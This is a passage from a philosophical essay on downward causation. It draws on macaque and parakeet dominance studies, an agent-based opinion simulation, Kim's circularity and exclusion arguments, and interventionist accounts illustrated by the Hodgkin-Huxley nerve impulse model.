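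Removing any monkey might have had these effects. Near the end of Flack and colleagues' study, vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female, and her absence did not have similar effects. But removing one low-ranking female is a poor comparison for removing three of the group's four adult males. The monkeys' behaviour provides better evidence. If the removals had started a contest for the vacant ranks, subordinates should have attacked dominant monkeys more often, but they did so less often.

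The experiment is good evidence that policing matters. It does not test whether monkeys respond to an estimate of power, because it removed the powerful monkeys and left the others' opinions of them unchanged. We would expect more trouble anyway once the three monkeys that broke up fights were gone. Flack and colleagues point out that effective interventions reached fewer than one fight in five, which suggests that the males' presence alone restrained the others. But a monkey that has learned from its own defeats to fear a particular male also has a reason to behave when he is around, even if it has no idea what the rest of the group thinks of him.

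All these findings come from one captive group. In *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, Beisner and McCowan (2013) studied seven captive groups of rhesus macaques and argued that some interventions that take sides can also keep the peace. Their study extends the evidence on policing to another species, but it covers what interveners do, not how other group members estimate the interveners' power.

### Opinions in a simulated society

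Researchers can inspect every component of a simulation at every step. *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (Widler, Kamińska and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation of 2,500 agents to look for Flack's strong form of downward causation. On each issue, an agent tallies points for every possible choice and states the choice with the most points. Agents also belong to identity groups, called labels.

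At each step, every agent picks another at random and hears that agent's preferred choice. If the two share a label, the listener gives that choice up to 20 more points. If their labels differ, the listener gives it one more point or ignores the message, depending on the setting. Agents occasionally drop their label and later adopt another, but they keep their opinions.

| Setting | Values tried |
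|---|---|
| Number of labels | 2, 6, 10 |
| Number of issues | 1, 5, 10 |
| Choices per issue | 2, 5, 10 |
| Issues discussed when two agents share a label | 1, 5, 20 |
| Points for a message from the same label | 1, 5, 20 |
| Messages from other labels | counted, ignored |
| Chance of dropping a label at each step | 0, 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |

They ran each combination of settings ten times. The chance of dropping a label mattered most, and it produced three regimes. In the independent regime, agents never change labels and ignore other labels. Agents who share a label settle on a single choice within about 500 steps, but agents with different labels never come to agree.

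In the parallel regime, agents change labels often. When each agent has a 0.01 chance of dropping its label at each step, about 25 do so every step. The labels come to favour the same choice after about 500 steps, before any label is unanimous, and all agents agree after 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

The iterative regime appears when agents rarely change labels. Agents with the same label first agree on one opinion, which often differs from that of other labels. Newcomers then bring in other opinions, so disagreement within labels rises again before the whole population converges. Convergence took about 10,000 steps when the chance of changing labels was 0.001, and 55,000 in one run when it was 0.0001. The boundary between the parallel and iterative regimes is not sharp, because it shifts with the other settings.

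Widler and colleagues measured agreement with two indices, one for the diversity of opinion within labels and one for the similarity between labels. They checked Flack's conditions by examining a single run of the iterative regime, with eight labels and five choices. In one label, one choice was ahead by step 50, and by step 200 almost every member was moving towards it. They conclude that the label's majority predicted what its members would do. Members also switched choices much less often after about the first ten steps, which Widler and colleagues take as the required separation of time scales. They state that mutual information increased, but the main text gives no figure for it.

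The model's rules make much of this outcome likely. Points never expire, so an agent's leading choice tends to build up a larger and larger lead, and majorities become slow to change. In the run Widler and colleagues examined, the lead an opposing choice had to overcome grew from about 2 points to about 10,000 in 200 steps. At 20 points a message, overturning it would take 500 contrary messages in a row. Agents also add points to whatever they hear most often, so they end up agreeing with those around them. The simulation shows that these rules are enough to produce a consensus and an aggregate that changes slowly. Showing that people follow such rules would take evidence about real voters, and Widler and colleagues call for empirical validation.

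They also suggest that the slow route to consensus produces a better-informed one. The model cannot test this, because its agents start with random opinions and no choice is right or wrong. In Flack's terms, the agents have no environment to learn about. They also call effective downward causation "strong emergence", which is a mistake on the usual definition because the program's rules and random draws determine every agent's next state.

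### Local signals that resemble the whole

The simulated agents may not estimate an aggregate at all. Each agent has only its tally and the next message. The distribution of opinion in its label affects which message it is likely to hear, but the agent would respond to that message in the same way whatever the other members thought. We can call the tally an estimate of the label's opinion, as Widler and colleagues do, but it is also the agent's own opinion.

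The macaque studies face the same difficulty. Suppose two monkeys are fighting and a third is deciding whether to step in. If both fighters have signalled to it in the past, it can expect them to give way, and it does not need to know what the other 45 mature monkeys think. A powerful monkey has received signals from most of the group, so it will usually have received them from both fighters. Its behaviour would then closely follow the group's consensus even if it only ever considered the two fighters.

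The scores that Brush and colleagues compared cannot show whether monkeys respond to the group's consensus or only to their own relationships. A score that used the whole network, giving more weight to signals from monkeys that themselves received many, accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. The simple score, which uses only the signals a monkey receives directly, accounted for 92 per cent. A monkey could therefore estimate its own power well without knowing about signals between others. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to study monkeys for which the predictions differ. For example, they could compare a monkey that has received signals from both fighters but few others with a monkey that has received signals from most of the group but not from these two fighters. The first should be readier to intervene if monkeys respond only to their own relationships, and the second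 should be readier if they respond to the consensus.

Experiments on monk parakeets, which readily form dominance hierarchies in captivity, come closer to such a test. In *Social Feedback and the Emergence of Rank in Animal Society*, Hobson and DeDeo (2015) found that after about a week, birds in two newly formed groups began to direct more of their aggression at others close to them in rank. This suggests that the birds had learned something about rank, though a bird could also learn from its own fights which opponents are nearly its equals.

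van der Marel, Francis and colleagues (2026), in *Social manipulations trigger shifts in group-level dominance patterns*, removed individual parakeets from their groups for eight days and then put them back. If the others had been responding only to rank, they should have treated a returning bird like any other bird of similar rank. Instead, returning birds received an average of 533 aggressive acts in the first observation period, while birds of similar rank had received 218 in the period before. The researchers conclude that aggression depended more on which bird held a position than on the position itself.

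This counts against the idea that rank alone guides the birds, but not against Flack's account as a whole, which allows components to respond to other things. The birds may have been defending positions they had gained during the absence. *Social manipulations* also has a procedural weakness, because the researchers caught every bird on removal days but only the returning bird on the day it went back. *Risk-taking incentives predict aggression heuristics in female gorillas* links females' choice of whom to attack partly to their individual needs, so aggression that follows rank is not enough to show that the animals are tracking rank.

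### Estimates that are wrong

A false report of a traffic jam can empty a motorway as well as a true one. The drivers are then responding to the report, since there is no jam to influence them. This would still seem to be downward causation in Flack's weak form, which does not require estimates to be correct. A better definition would also require that the aggregate helps to produce the estimates, and that a different aggregate would have led to different estimates.

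A monkey may be wrong about the consensus, for instance by thinking that the group fears a male when it does not. Its behaviour is then caused by its own mistake rather than by the consensus. The group may also be wrong about the male, who has grown old and weak. A monkey that judges the consensus correctly is then influenced by a real consensus, even though that consensus no longer reflects the male's fighting ability.

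A mistaken consensus can last because acting on it helps make it true. If a group overestimates an old male's strength and nobody challenges him, he can keep breaking up fights without harm to himself, as the group expects. Flack accepts that components can tune their behaviour to a slowly changing aggregate even when it summarises the system poorly, but expects such a system to fail eventually.

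Flack states her conditions in two ways, which can give different results when everyone follows a mistaken ranking. Her general statement of the strong form requires mutual information between the aggregate and the components' behaviour, which could be high in this case. When she applies the conditions to the macaques, she instead requires mutual information between power and the underlying fighting abilities, which a mistaken ranking would lack. The first version measures how closely behaviour follows the aggregate, and the second measures how accurate the aggregate is. The first is more relevant to downward causation, because an inaccurate aggregate can still influence the parts.

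An experiment could separate these possibilities by controlling what a monkey sees. Because the display is silent, researchers might use videos rather than sound recordings, showing many members of the monkey's group signalling to a male it has never fought. If the monkey became more cautious around him, its own history with him could not explain the change. If the group's real opinion of him had not changed, the result would show that an estimate is enough to alter behaviour.

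To show that the consensus itself has an influence, the researchers would also have to change it. They could let the male lose repeatedly to several other monkeys until those monkeys stopped signalling to him, while some of the group watched and the rest were kept where they couldn't see. On Flack's account, only the monkeys that saw the signals stop should become bolder with him, at least until the others noticed how they were behaving. If both groups changed at once, the cause would have to be something other than their estimates, such as a change in the male's own manner after his defeats.

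## Whether a whole can act on its own parts

In every case so far, from Campbell's termites to Flack's macaques, we could trace the influence on a part back to other parts or to earlier wholes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave two arguments that a whole cannot influence its parts in any other way. The circularity argument is about effects at the same moment, and the exclusion argument is about later effects.

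The jam on the ring road can illustrate both. At 8:05 thirty vehicles are jammed at the bridge, and a van stopped in the middle of them is still there at 8:06. Suppose every driver follows fixed rules, so that the positions and speeds of all the vehicles at one moment determine what they do next.

Kim accepted that large things can affect small things that are not part of them. In *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999), he describes a one-kilogram vase that falls from a second-floor window and scatters air molecules on its way down. No part of the vase has a mass of one kilogram, so the vase has a power that none of its parts has.

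### The circularity argument

Applied to the van, the argument runs as follows:

1. The positions and speeds of all the vehicles at 8:05, including the van's speed of zero, determine that there is a jam at the bridge at 8:05.
2. A thing can use the powers that a property gives it only if it already has that property.
3. Suppose that the jam at 8:05 causes the van to stand still at 8:05.
4. Then the van is only now coming to stand still, and does not already do so.
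5. The van's standing still therefore cannot yet help to make up the jam.
6. So the jam lacks something it depends on and cannot act on the van, which contradicts the supposition.

Step 1 makes the jam depend on the van. Step 4 relies on reading "causes the van to stand still" as "brings the van to a standstill", since the jam would have nothing to do if the van were already standing. Steps 5 and 6 then follow from the principle in step 2, which Kim calls the causal-power actuality principle. Kim admits that anyone who gives up this principle can still believe in simultaneous mutual causation.

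Another weakness is that the argument works only if the jam could not exist without the van. A jam of thirty vehicles would still be a jam if the van crept forward, so the other twenty-nine could form a jam and hold the van in place without circularity. But this does not show that a whole can act on its own part, because the cause is then the other vehicles and not a jam that includes the van. The other vehicles also need time to act, since the van's driver has to see the brake lights ahead and respond.

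El-Hani and Queiroz discuss John Symons's attempt to save the simultaneous version of downward causation. In his example, a dean tells new law students to look left and right, because one of the three will be gone by the end of the year. Symons imagines that this remark is a law of nature. Each student's chance of graduating would then depend on the seating plan, and moving everyone from a row into a circle would lower the average chance from 66 to 50 per cent. The plan affects the students' prospects, which are not part of the plan, so there is no circularity. But those prospects concern what happens later, and they depend on who sits beside whom, which is a relation among the parts. Symons concedes that the example is contrived, because the imagined law already mentions the arrangement.

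### The exclusion argument

The circle disappears if the effect comes later, because the van's state at 8:06 is not part of what makes up the jam at 8:05. Kim considers such cases commonplace. When he walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, his limbs and organs are in the kitchen ten seconds later. The difficulty is that something else seems to have caused the later effect already:

1. *Supervenience.* Any traffic with exactly these positions and speeds contains this jam.
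2. *Causal closure.* If the van's standing still at 8:06 has a sufficient cause, it has a sufficient micro cause. Here that is the positions and speeds of the vehicles at 8:05, together with the drivers' rules.
3. *Irreducibility.* The jam is something other than that arrangement of vehicles.
4. *No systematic overdetermination.* Events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
5. Therefore the jam does not cause the van to stand still at 8:06.

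Closure implies that the van's stop has a micro cause. Supervenience ties the jam to an arrangement of vehicles that is sufficient for it, so such an arrangement is present whenever the jam acts. Irreducibility makes the jam and the arrangement two distinct candidates, and the last premise does not allow both to be causes. Two bullets can strike a man at the same instant, each enough to kill him, but it would be odd if everything a jam did involved such a coincidence. The arrangement also cannot cause the jam, which then stops the van, because the arrangement makes up the jam at 8:05 rather than producing it afterwards.

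Kim also argued for the micro cause without mentioning closure, in the 1999 paper and again in *Emergence: Core ideas and issues* (Kim, 2006). If the arrangement guarantees the jam, and the jam guarantees that the van will be standing still a minute later, then the arrangement guarantees it too. Anyone who rejects the exclusion argument by denying closure must therefore also answer this shorter argument.

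If macro properties never affect anything at the micro level, they never affect one another either. A jam at the bridge can cause a second jam at the junction behind it only by stopping the vehicles there. Similarly, Kim points out, we relieve a pain by changing the nervous-system state it depends on.

Kim's argument assumes that the macro property is irreducible, but many macro properties are reducible, so Kim did not conclude that only particles cause things. On Kim's account, we reduce a property by defining it through its causes and effects and then finding what fits the definition. For example, we could define a traffic jam as a standing queue that holds up whatever joins it. Thirty stationary vehicles fit that definition, so this jam has exactly the powers that those vehicles have together, and the jam and the vehicles are a single cause. Kim also exempts properties that consist in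 having certain parts in a certain arrangement.

The exclusion argument therefore implies that a macro property either reduces to the parts and their arrangement and keeps its effects, or does not reduce and has none. This is easy to accept for jams but much harder for conscious experience, which Kim thought the most promising candidate for an irreducible property. If Kim is right on both points, the painful feeling of a burn has no effect on whether we pull our hand away.

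### Causation within a level, composition between levels

Craver and Bechtel agree with Kim that a whole does not cause what its parts are doing. One of their reasons comes from the theory that a cause passes on some conserved quantity, such as energy or electric charge. Colliding billiard balls can do this, but a whole cannot collide with its own part, and the whole's charge already includes the part's.

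Biologists nevertheless explain what cells do by what the animal is doing. Craver and Bechtel translate such explanations into "mechanistically mediated effects", which combine causation within a level with composition between levels. In their main example, Hal starts a tennis match and his muscle cells soon use more glucose. Playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals arriving at his muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells contract, which converts ATP, the molecule that supplies their energy, into ADP. The extra ADP lets the late steps in the breakdown of glucose proceed, which lets the earlier steps proceed, so the cells use more glucose. The link between the match and the nerve signals is composition, and every later link is ordinary causation inside the body, even though the explanation makes it sound as if Hal, or his playing, acts on his cells.

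The same is true of the van. The jam at 8:05 consists partly of a lorry standing just ahead of it. Because the lorry is there, the van's driver keeps a foot on the brake. The jam has no influence on the van beyond this.

In another of Craver and Bechtel's examples, a vendor pushes a cart full of hot dogs to a street corner. The hot dogs arrive because the cart does, but their journey is part of the cart's journey, so moving them is not a separate task from moving the cart.

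The translation is convincing for all these cases, and it removes the circularity by giving up the claim that a whole causes changes in its own parts. But it does not answer the exclusion argument. Craver and Bechtel assume from the start that higher-level causes exist, and they set aside whether such causes have powers beyond those of the organised parts. If an opponent's serve makes Hal run to the left, one whole affects another at the same level, and Kim can still ask why the molecules involved are not enough to account for it.

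### Macro causes as sums of micro causes

Mark Bedau answers that question in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 2002). He accepts that macro things affect micro things later on, and holds that a weakly emergent macro cause is nothing more than many micro causes added together over time. As with order parameters, the jam then does not compete with the vehicles that make it up, just as a crew of eight moving a boat does not add a ninth force to those of its members.

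Bedau's main illustration comes from the Game of Life, in which a "glider" is a small pattern that travels across the grid and a "glider gun" is a larger pattern that keeps producing gliders. One such gun releases a glider every 46 steps. Each glider turns on a certain cell in its path for four steps, and the cell then stays off for 42 until the next glider arrives. The gun is responsible for this rhythm, but each cell still follows the rule based on its neighbours' states, so the gun breaks no micro law.

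This cell is not part of the gun, so the example is closer to a stone breaking a window than to a whole acting on itself. Bedau's reasoning still covers the disputed case, in which a whole acts on its own parts, because a whole can affect the conditions for its own survival. A traffic jam, for example, holds up the vehicles that will make it up a minute later.

Bedau rejects the exclusion argument's irreducibility premise, at least for each particular jam on each occasion. Kim could accept this, because he offers the same option for reducible properties. Bedau's reply therefore defends the everyday claim that jams stop vans well, but not the claim that jams have powers their vehicles lack. He does not want to defend the second claim, and regards such powers as irrelevant to present-day science.

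Bedau still wants to keep a separate role for macro explanations. He compares the gun with a disorderly collection of cells that happens to release six evenly spaced gliders. A cell-by-cell history explains both streams equally well. But it leaves out that the gun would produce more gliders if we destroyed the first six, and that many differently built guns would have produced the same stream. Likewise, a different set of thirty vehicles would have held up the van just as well. Some philosophers think this kind of dependence makes something a cause, but Bedau needs only the weaker claim that it belongs in a full explanation.

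### Determination by a principle of organisation

Another response is to accept downward influence but deny that it is causation in the usual sense. Aristotle distinguished formal causes from efficient causes, which bring things about. If a jam influences the van only as a formal cause, it does not compete with the lorry ahead, which is an efficient cause.

One problem with this response is that its supporters disagree about what the downward cause is. In *The Metaphysics of Downward Causation*, Tabaczek finds that some authors, including Donald Campbell and Polanyi, mean general laws, principles or boundary conditions, while others mean particular events or things. Another problem, which Menno Hulswit pointed out, is that organising, selecting and restraining are not the same as bringing about. El-Hani had argued for formal causation in earlier work, but El-Hani and Queiroz came to prefer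 the term "downward determination", and Hulswit's criticism strengthened that preference.

On El-Hani and Queiroz's account, a general principle of organisation, *W*, determines a particular process, *p*, among the parts if *p* is more likely with *W* than without it. Suppose a van has a one per cent chance of standing still at any given moment on an open road and an 80 per cent chance in a jam. In this sense, being organised as a jam determines that the vehicles stand still. El-Hani and Queiroz call this influence subtractive because it removes possible behaviours and does not produce new effects. *Downward Determination as a Non-Causal Probability-Raising Relation* (El-Hani, 2013) also distinguishes events that produce an effect from properties that are relevant to it. A lorry's braking would be the productive event, and belonging to a jam would be a relevant property.

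The definition has trouble separating a whole's influence on its parts from the meaning of the word we use for the whole. A van in a jam is more likely to be standing still partly because we would not call it a jam if the vehicles were moving freely. If we avoid this problem by considering only what the van does later, the definition closely resembles the view that a cause is whatever makes its effect more likely, and it is unclear why we should call the relation non-causal.

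The change of wording probably does not escape the circularity argument either. Kim stated the principle in step 2 for "causal/determinative powers", so it already covers determination. El-Hani and Queiroz themselves say that the problem is worse when the downward cause is a particular event, but remains when it is a general principle. They could reply that a principle of organisation does not use powers at all. That would remove the circle, but the whole would no longer be acting on its parts.

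The exclusion argument does not apply to downward determination, because the principle and the vehicles are no longer competing causes of the same effect. But El-Hani and Queiroz avoid the argument by answering a different question from Kim's. Kim asked what emergent properties do, on the assumption that a property without causal powers is not real. El-Hani and Queiroz suggest that emergent properties could be real as universals, general features that many things can share, without having causal powers of their own. That may be a reasonable view of properties, but it concedes Kim's conclusion that emergent properties are not additional causes. It instead offers an account of why the parts behave within a certain range.

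### Do the micro laws leave anything open?

George Ellis and Robert Bishop dispute the closure premise directly. They argue that the micro laws leave some outcomes open and that the wider context determines them. Bishop argued, largely from convection rolls, that the laws supply necessary but not sufficient conditions. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, makes a more general case based on machines and living things.

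Ellis starts from the fact that organisms and machines are open systems. They take in energy and materials and give off heat and waste, so nobody could predict their behavior from their internal state alone. Conditions at other levels also set constraints in the micro-level equations, and these constraints can change with time. For example, closing a light switch completes a circuit and changes the motion of billions of electrons. Ellis concludes that only the two levels together are causally complete.

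The ring road is an open system too. If a lorry joins from a slip road half a minute after 8:05 and pulls in ahead of the van, we can work out where the van is at 8:06 from a list of the vehicles at 8:05 only if the list covers the slip roads as well as the ring. The general reply to Ellis is that outside conditions are also micro facts, once we draw the system widely enough. The finger on the light switch consists of molecules, and the switch is closed when certain atoms are touching. Bedau therefore counts whatever enters or leaves an open system among its micro facts. Similarly, Sartenaer argues in *Sixteen Years Later* that reductionists have always been entitled to mention how the parts are related to one another and to their environment. If we forbid this, nearly everything becomes emergent.

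The wider system has to be very large. Light covers 18 million kilometres in a minute, and nothing travels faster. Strictly, a micro state at 8:05 that guarantees where the van will be at 8:06 has to include everything within that distance, in case some influence, such as a radio warning, is on its way. This is far more than the parts of the jam, so Ellis is right that a system's parts do not by themselves determine what happens inside it. But other micro facts may settle what the parts leave open, and the exclusion argument needs only a sufficient micro cause somewhere.

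Ellis also argues from symmetry. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, but a crystal is not, because its atoms sit at some places and not at others. He concludes that nobody could derive the crystal's behaviour from the laws in a purely bottom-up way, even in principle, because the crystal lacks their symmetry.

The traffic shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that a hundred identical vehicles are on the ring and the drivers' rules are the same all the way round. Let *x* be a state of the traffic, *T* the rule that takes each state to the next, and *R* a rotation of the whole pattern by a hundredth of a turn. Since the rules are the same everywhere, rotating the traffic and then letting it move gives the same result as letting it move and then rotating it:

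*T*(*Rx*) = *R*(*Tx*)

If the vehicles start evenly spaced and at equal speeds, the rotation changes nothing, so *Rx* = *x*. Then *Tx* = *R*(*Tx*), so the next state is also evenly spaced, and no jam can ever form. But if one vehicle starts slightly too close to the next, *Rx* is different from *x*, and the symmetry of the rules no longer keeps the traffic even. The jam forms where it does because of the starting positions, which are micro facts. Ellis has shown that symmetrical laws alone cannot produce an asymmetrical outcome, but the reductionist relies on both the laws and the micro state.

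Openness, changing constraints and broken symmetry are not evidence against closure at the micro level, but this does not prove that the micro level is closed.

Philosophers usually state the closure premise for the physical domain as a whole. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several wordings, including the claim that "physical effects have their chances fully determined by physical events alone", which allows for micro laws that are not deterministic. But jams are physical too, so closure of the physical domain gives us no reason to prefer the vehicles to the jam as causes. To exclude the jam, we need the stronger claim that the finer level is closed, which does not follow from the weaker one.

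*From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation* (2024) accepts that the physical domain may be closed but denies that this implies anything about exclusion. Its test case is the addition of forces. If one tug pulls a ship north and another pulls it east with equal force, the ship moves north-east, although neither tug pulls it that way. The paper argues that causation of this kind involves more than one level and cannot be reduced to one. But Kim already allows that a whole, such as the falling vase, can have powers that its parts lack individually. The combined force follows from the two pulls and the angle between them, so it looks like another reducible power.

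In *Physicalism, Emergence and Downward Causation*, the philosopher Richard Campbell (not Donald) and Bickhard reject the argument's picture of the world, in which basic particles at the bottom level do all the causing. They hold that modern physics has no such particles, only processes of various scales and complexity. They may be right about physics, but the argument about the van needs only a finer description that fixes both the coarser one and what happens next. A description of processes could do that as well as a description of particles. Kim anticipated this objection and thought it an open question whether quantum mechanics would make any substantial difference.

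### Strong, medium and weak versions

In *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation*, Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (2000) distinguish strong, medium and weak versions of downward causation. They judge that the strong version conflicts with contemporary science and that the medium and weak versions are the most promising, though both have problems.

In the strong version, the whole acts on its parts as an ordinary efficient cause. El-Hani and Queiroz explain that this requires the higher level to be made of a different kind of substance from the lower one. If the effect is simultaneous, the circularity argument counts against this version. If the effect is later, the version is coherent but requires that the micro level not be closed, and nobody has found a gap in that closure. Craver and Bechtel say in a note that their approach can accommodate all three versions. It is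 hard to see how it could accommodate this one, because it applies only to wholes that the organised parts fully explain.

The weak version treats the higher level as an attractor. On a crowded ring road, for example, many different starting arrangements lead to a travelling jam, and the jam re-forms if a few drivers briefly disturb it. The whole consists only of organised parts, so neither of Kim's arguments counts against this version. But saying that the traffic moves towards an attractor does not identify anything that pushes it there. The weak version is a true description of how the whole behaves, but it is doubtful whether "causation" is the right word for it. Emmeche and colleagues also doubt that it can feasibly describe how a cell relates to its molecules, or a mind to its brain.

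The medium version is closest to what Polanyi and many biologists have in mind. In this version, earlier states of the whole act as boundary conditions that select which of several possible micro states comes next. Emmeche and colleagues suggest that thoughts might constrain the states of the nervous system in this way. They also say that the higher level has a substance of its own, and El-Hani and Queiroz complain that this makes the medium version hard to tell apart from the strong one. The medium version then faces the same objections as the strong one, unless we drop the extra substance. Dropping it leaves the claim that the way the traffic is organised at 8:05 limits where the van can be at 8:06. That claim is true, and it survives both arguments as long as we accept, with Bedau, that the organisation limits the van only through what the other vehicles do.

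## What experiments that change a whole can show

If the police clear the other vehicles from the bridge at 8:05 and the van has moved off by 8:06, most people would conclude that the jam was holding it up, without first asking whether the jam has powers that its vehicles lack. In a 2003 book, the philosopher James Woodward set out the interventionist account of causation, which turns this reasoning into a definition. A variable *X* causes a variable *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probabilities of its values, while we hold suitable background variables fixed.

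### Interventions and variables

An intervention is an outside change to *X* that can affect *Y* only through *X*. Baumgartner (2009), in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, quotes Woodward's four conditions. The intervention must change *X*, override whatever normally sets *X*, have no route to *Y* that bypasses *X*, and be uncorrelated with other causes of *Y* that bypass *X*.

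In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward (2020) gives the example of a monkey's rank and its level of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. If researchers move a low-ranking monkey to a troop of smaller animals, his rank rises and so does his serotonin. A drug that raises his serotonin also raises his rank. But if the new troop also had better food, the move would not be a proper intervention on rank, because the food might have raised his serotonin.

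The definition does not require force, energy or anything else to pass from cause to effect, so Craver and Bechtel's point that a whole cannot collide with its own part is no objection to it. Woodward agrees that wholes do not act on their parts, but denies that scientists mean this by downward causation. On the interventionist account, causes and effects are variables, such as ranks or the voltage across a cell's membrane. Wholes and parts are things, so the cell itself cannot be a cause in this sense.

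This is too permissive. Turning a wheel also turns its spokes, so the wheel's angle would count as a cause of each spoke's angle. Woodward therefore requires that cause and effect be independently fixable: logic, definitions and the structure of the system must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other. Saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly fail this test, because nobody can do the second without the first. The wheel and its spoke also fail, as do the jam at 8:05 and the van's speed at 8:05, if we define the jam as including the stationary van. Woodward's test therefore gives the same result as Kim's circularity argument for simultaneous effects, but leaves open whether the jam at 8:05 affects the van at 8:06.

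### The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane

Woodward's main example of downward causation is the nerve impulse. A nerve cell's membrane stores electric charge, and protein channels in it let particular ions through. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of how the voltage across the membrane changes:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − Σ *g*ᵢ(*V*, *t*)(*V* − *E*ᵢ)

Here *V* is the voltage inside the cell relative to the outside, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is any current an experimenter injects. The sum adds up the currents carried by the different ions. For each ion, *g*ᵢ is the conductance, which measures how easily the ion crosses the membrane, and *E*ᵢ is the voltage at which its inward and outward flows balance.

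At rest, *V* is about −65 millivolts. The balancing voltage is about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium, so sodium pushes the voltage up and potassium pulls it down. If the sodium conductance of a resting membrane jumps to one millisiemens per square centimetre, the sodium current becomes 1 × (−65 − 50), or −115 microamps per square centimetre. The minus sign means the current flows inwards. With a typical capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, the voltage starts to rise at more than 100 millivolts per millisecond.

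The voltage also affects the channels, which is why each *g* in the equation depends on *V*. Once the voltage passes a threshold, its rise opens more sodium channels, which raise it further. About a millisecond later the sodium channels close, potassium channels open, and the voltage falls again. Noble treats this loop as the standard example of causation in both directions: the channels change the voltage (upward), and the voltage opens and closes the channels (downward). Under the later definition by Noble and colleagues, however, both halves would count as upward, because both are part of the equations.

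In a cell that is firing freely, the voltage and the channels keep changing each other, so it is hard to measure either influence separately. Hodgkin and Huxley solved this problem in the squid's giant nerve fibre with a device called a voltage clamp. One electrode measures the voltage. An amplifier compares it with a value the experimenter has chosen and injects whatever current will remove the difference. The amplifier, rather than the channels, then controls the voltage.

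The clamp also measures what the channels do. While it holds *V* constant, d*V*/d*t* is zero, so the equation becomes

*I* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*V*, *t*)(*V* − *E*ᵢ)

and the injected current equals the total current through the membrane. When Hodgkin and Huxley stepped the voltage from its resting value to near zero, current flowed inwards for a millisecond or so and then outwards for the rest of the step. Replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with another substance abolished the early inward current, so they could separate the sodium current from the potassium current. Dividing each current by *V* − *E* gives the conductance. For example, an inward sodium current of 1,000 microamps at zero millivolts means a conductance of 1,000/50, or 20 millisiemens.

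They found that a step in voltage makes the sodium conductance rise quickly and then fall while the voltage stays constant. The potassium conductance rises more slowly and stays high. From these measurements they calculated how an unclamped fibre should behave. The calculated impulse had nearly the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with a measured 21.2. This is strong evidence that the voltage controls the channels in a normal cell and not only under the clamp.

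Experiments on the channels show that influence also runs in the opposite direction. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, prevents the impulse by blocking sodium channels. The two influences form a cycle, but Woodward considers this coherent, because each takes a little time and an experimenter can interrupt either one while testing the other. Craver has proposed that a part helps to constitute a whole's activity if changing either one changes the other. Woodward notes that the voltage and the conductances seem to meet this criterion even though their relation is causal, and the same would be true of many other feedback loops. Changing the part and the whole in turn is therefore not enough to tell constitution from causation.

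It is less clear that the voltage belongs to the whole cell. A channel opens because the electric field across the membrane moves charged segments of the protein, and that field comes mainly from nearby charges. Hodgkin and Huxley ran a wire along the inside of the fibre to make the voltage the same everywhere. Without the wire, the voltage differs from place to place, which allows an impulse to travel. The channel therefore responds only to its immediate surroundings, much like a fluid element in a convection roll.

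Woodward's defence of downward causation survives this point because it claims less than Bishop's. It requires only that, for a given voltage, the exact arrangement of charges makes no further difference to what the channels do. If that is true, we can call the voltage the cause without leaving out anything relevant to the channels' behaviour. The clamp experiments show that voltage, a macro variable, affects the channels, but no result from them could show that it does anything beyond what the charges do.

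### Which level makes the difference?

If the voltage and the detailed arrangement of charges are both candidate causes, we need a way to choose between them. *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies, 2009) proposes that a cause has to make a difference to its effect. *F* makes a difference to *G* if, among the situations most similar to the actual one, *G* occurs in all of those where *F* is present and in none of those where *F* is absent.

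They illustrate this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at red targets and pecks at a crimson one. In the table, the macro state *M* is the target's being red, which either of two micro states, *N*₁ and *N*₂, can realise. The behaviour *B* is pecking. The last column describes another pigeon, trained to peck only at crimson.

| Micro state | Macro state | Pigeon trained on red | Pigeon trained on crimson |
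|---|---|---|---|
| *N*₁ (crimson) | *M* | *B* | *B* |
| *N*₂ (scarlet) | *M* | *B* | no *B* |
| *N*₃ (green) | not *M* | no *B* | no *B* |

The pigeon trained on red stops pecking (*B*) if the target is no longer red (*M*), but not if a scarlet target (*N*₂) replaces a crimson one (*N*₁). Being red, rather than being crimson, therefore makes the difference, although a crimson target is enough to make the pigeon peck. The pigeon trained on crimson ignores a scarlet target even though it is red, so for this pigeon the difference-maker is being crimson rather than being red.

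Sometimes both levels pass the test. Suppose the second pigeon's laboratory has only crimson and green targets, and a scarlet one is a remote possibility. Every red target the pigeon could easily have seen is then crimson, so both redness and crimson make a difference to its pecking. List and Menzies prove that a macro state and its micro basis can both be causes when the effect depends on the macro state having its actual basis. Whether a micro cause excludes a macro one therefore depends on the particular system, whereas Kim's defenders had treated exclusion as a general truth about causation.

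List and Menzies apply this to research by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded from neurons that encode where a monkey intends to reach. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets the monkey would reach for. It was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention, rather than the exact sequence of firing, made the difference to its movement.

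But the recordings do not establish this. To test it, researchers would have to replace one firing sequence with another that had the same rate and see whether the monkey still reached for the same target. List and Menzies acknowledge that they initially assumed, without justification, that the sequence would not matter. They then defend the assumption partly by appealing to how people ordinarily make causal claims. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* casts doubt on this appeal. In three experiments, laypeople were willing to count both a macro property and the micro properties that realise it as causes. This result counts against Kim's view that the exclusion argument's picture of causation is intuitive, and against the idea that macro causes ordinarily exclude micro ones.

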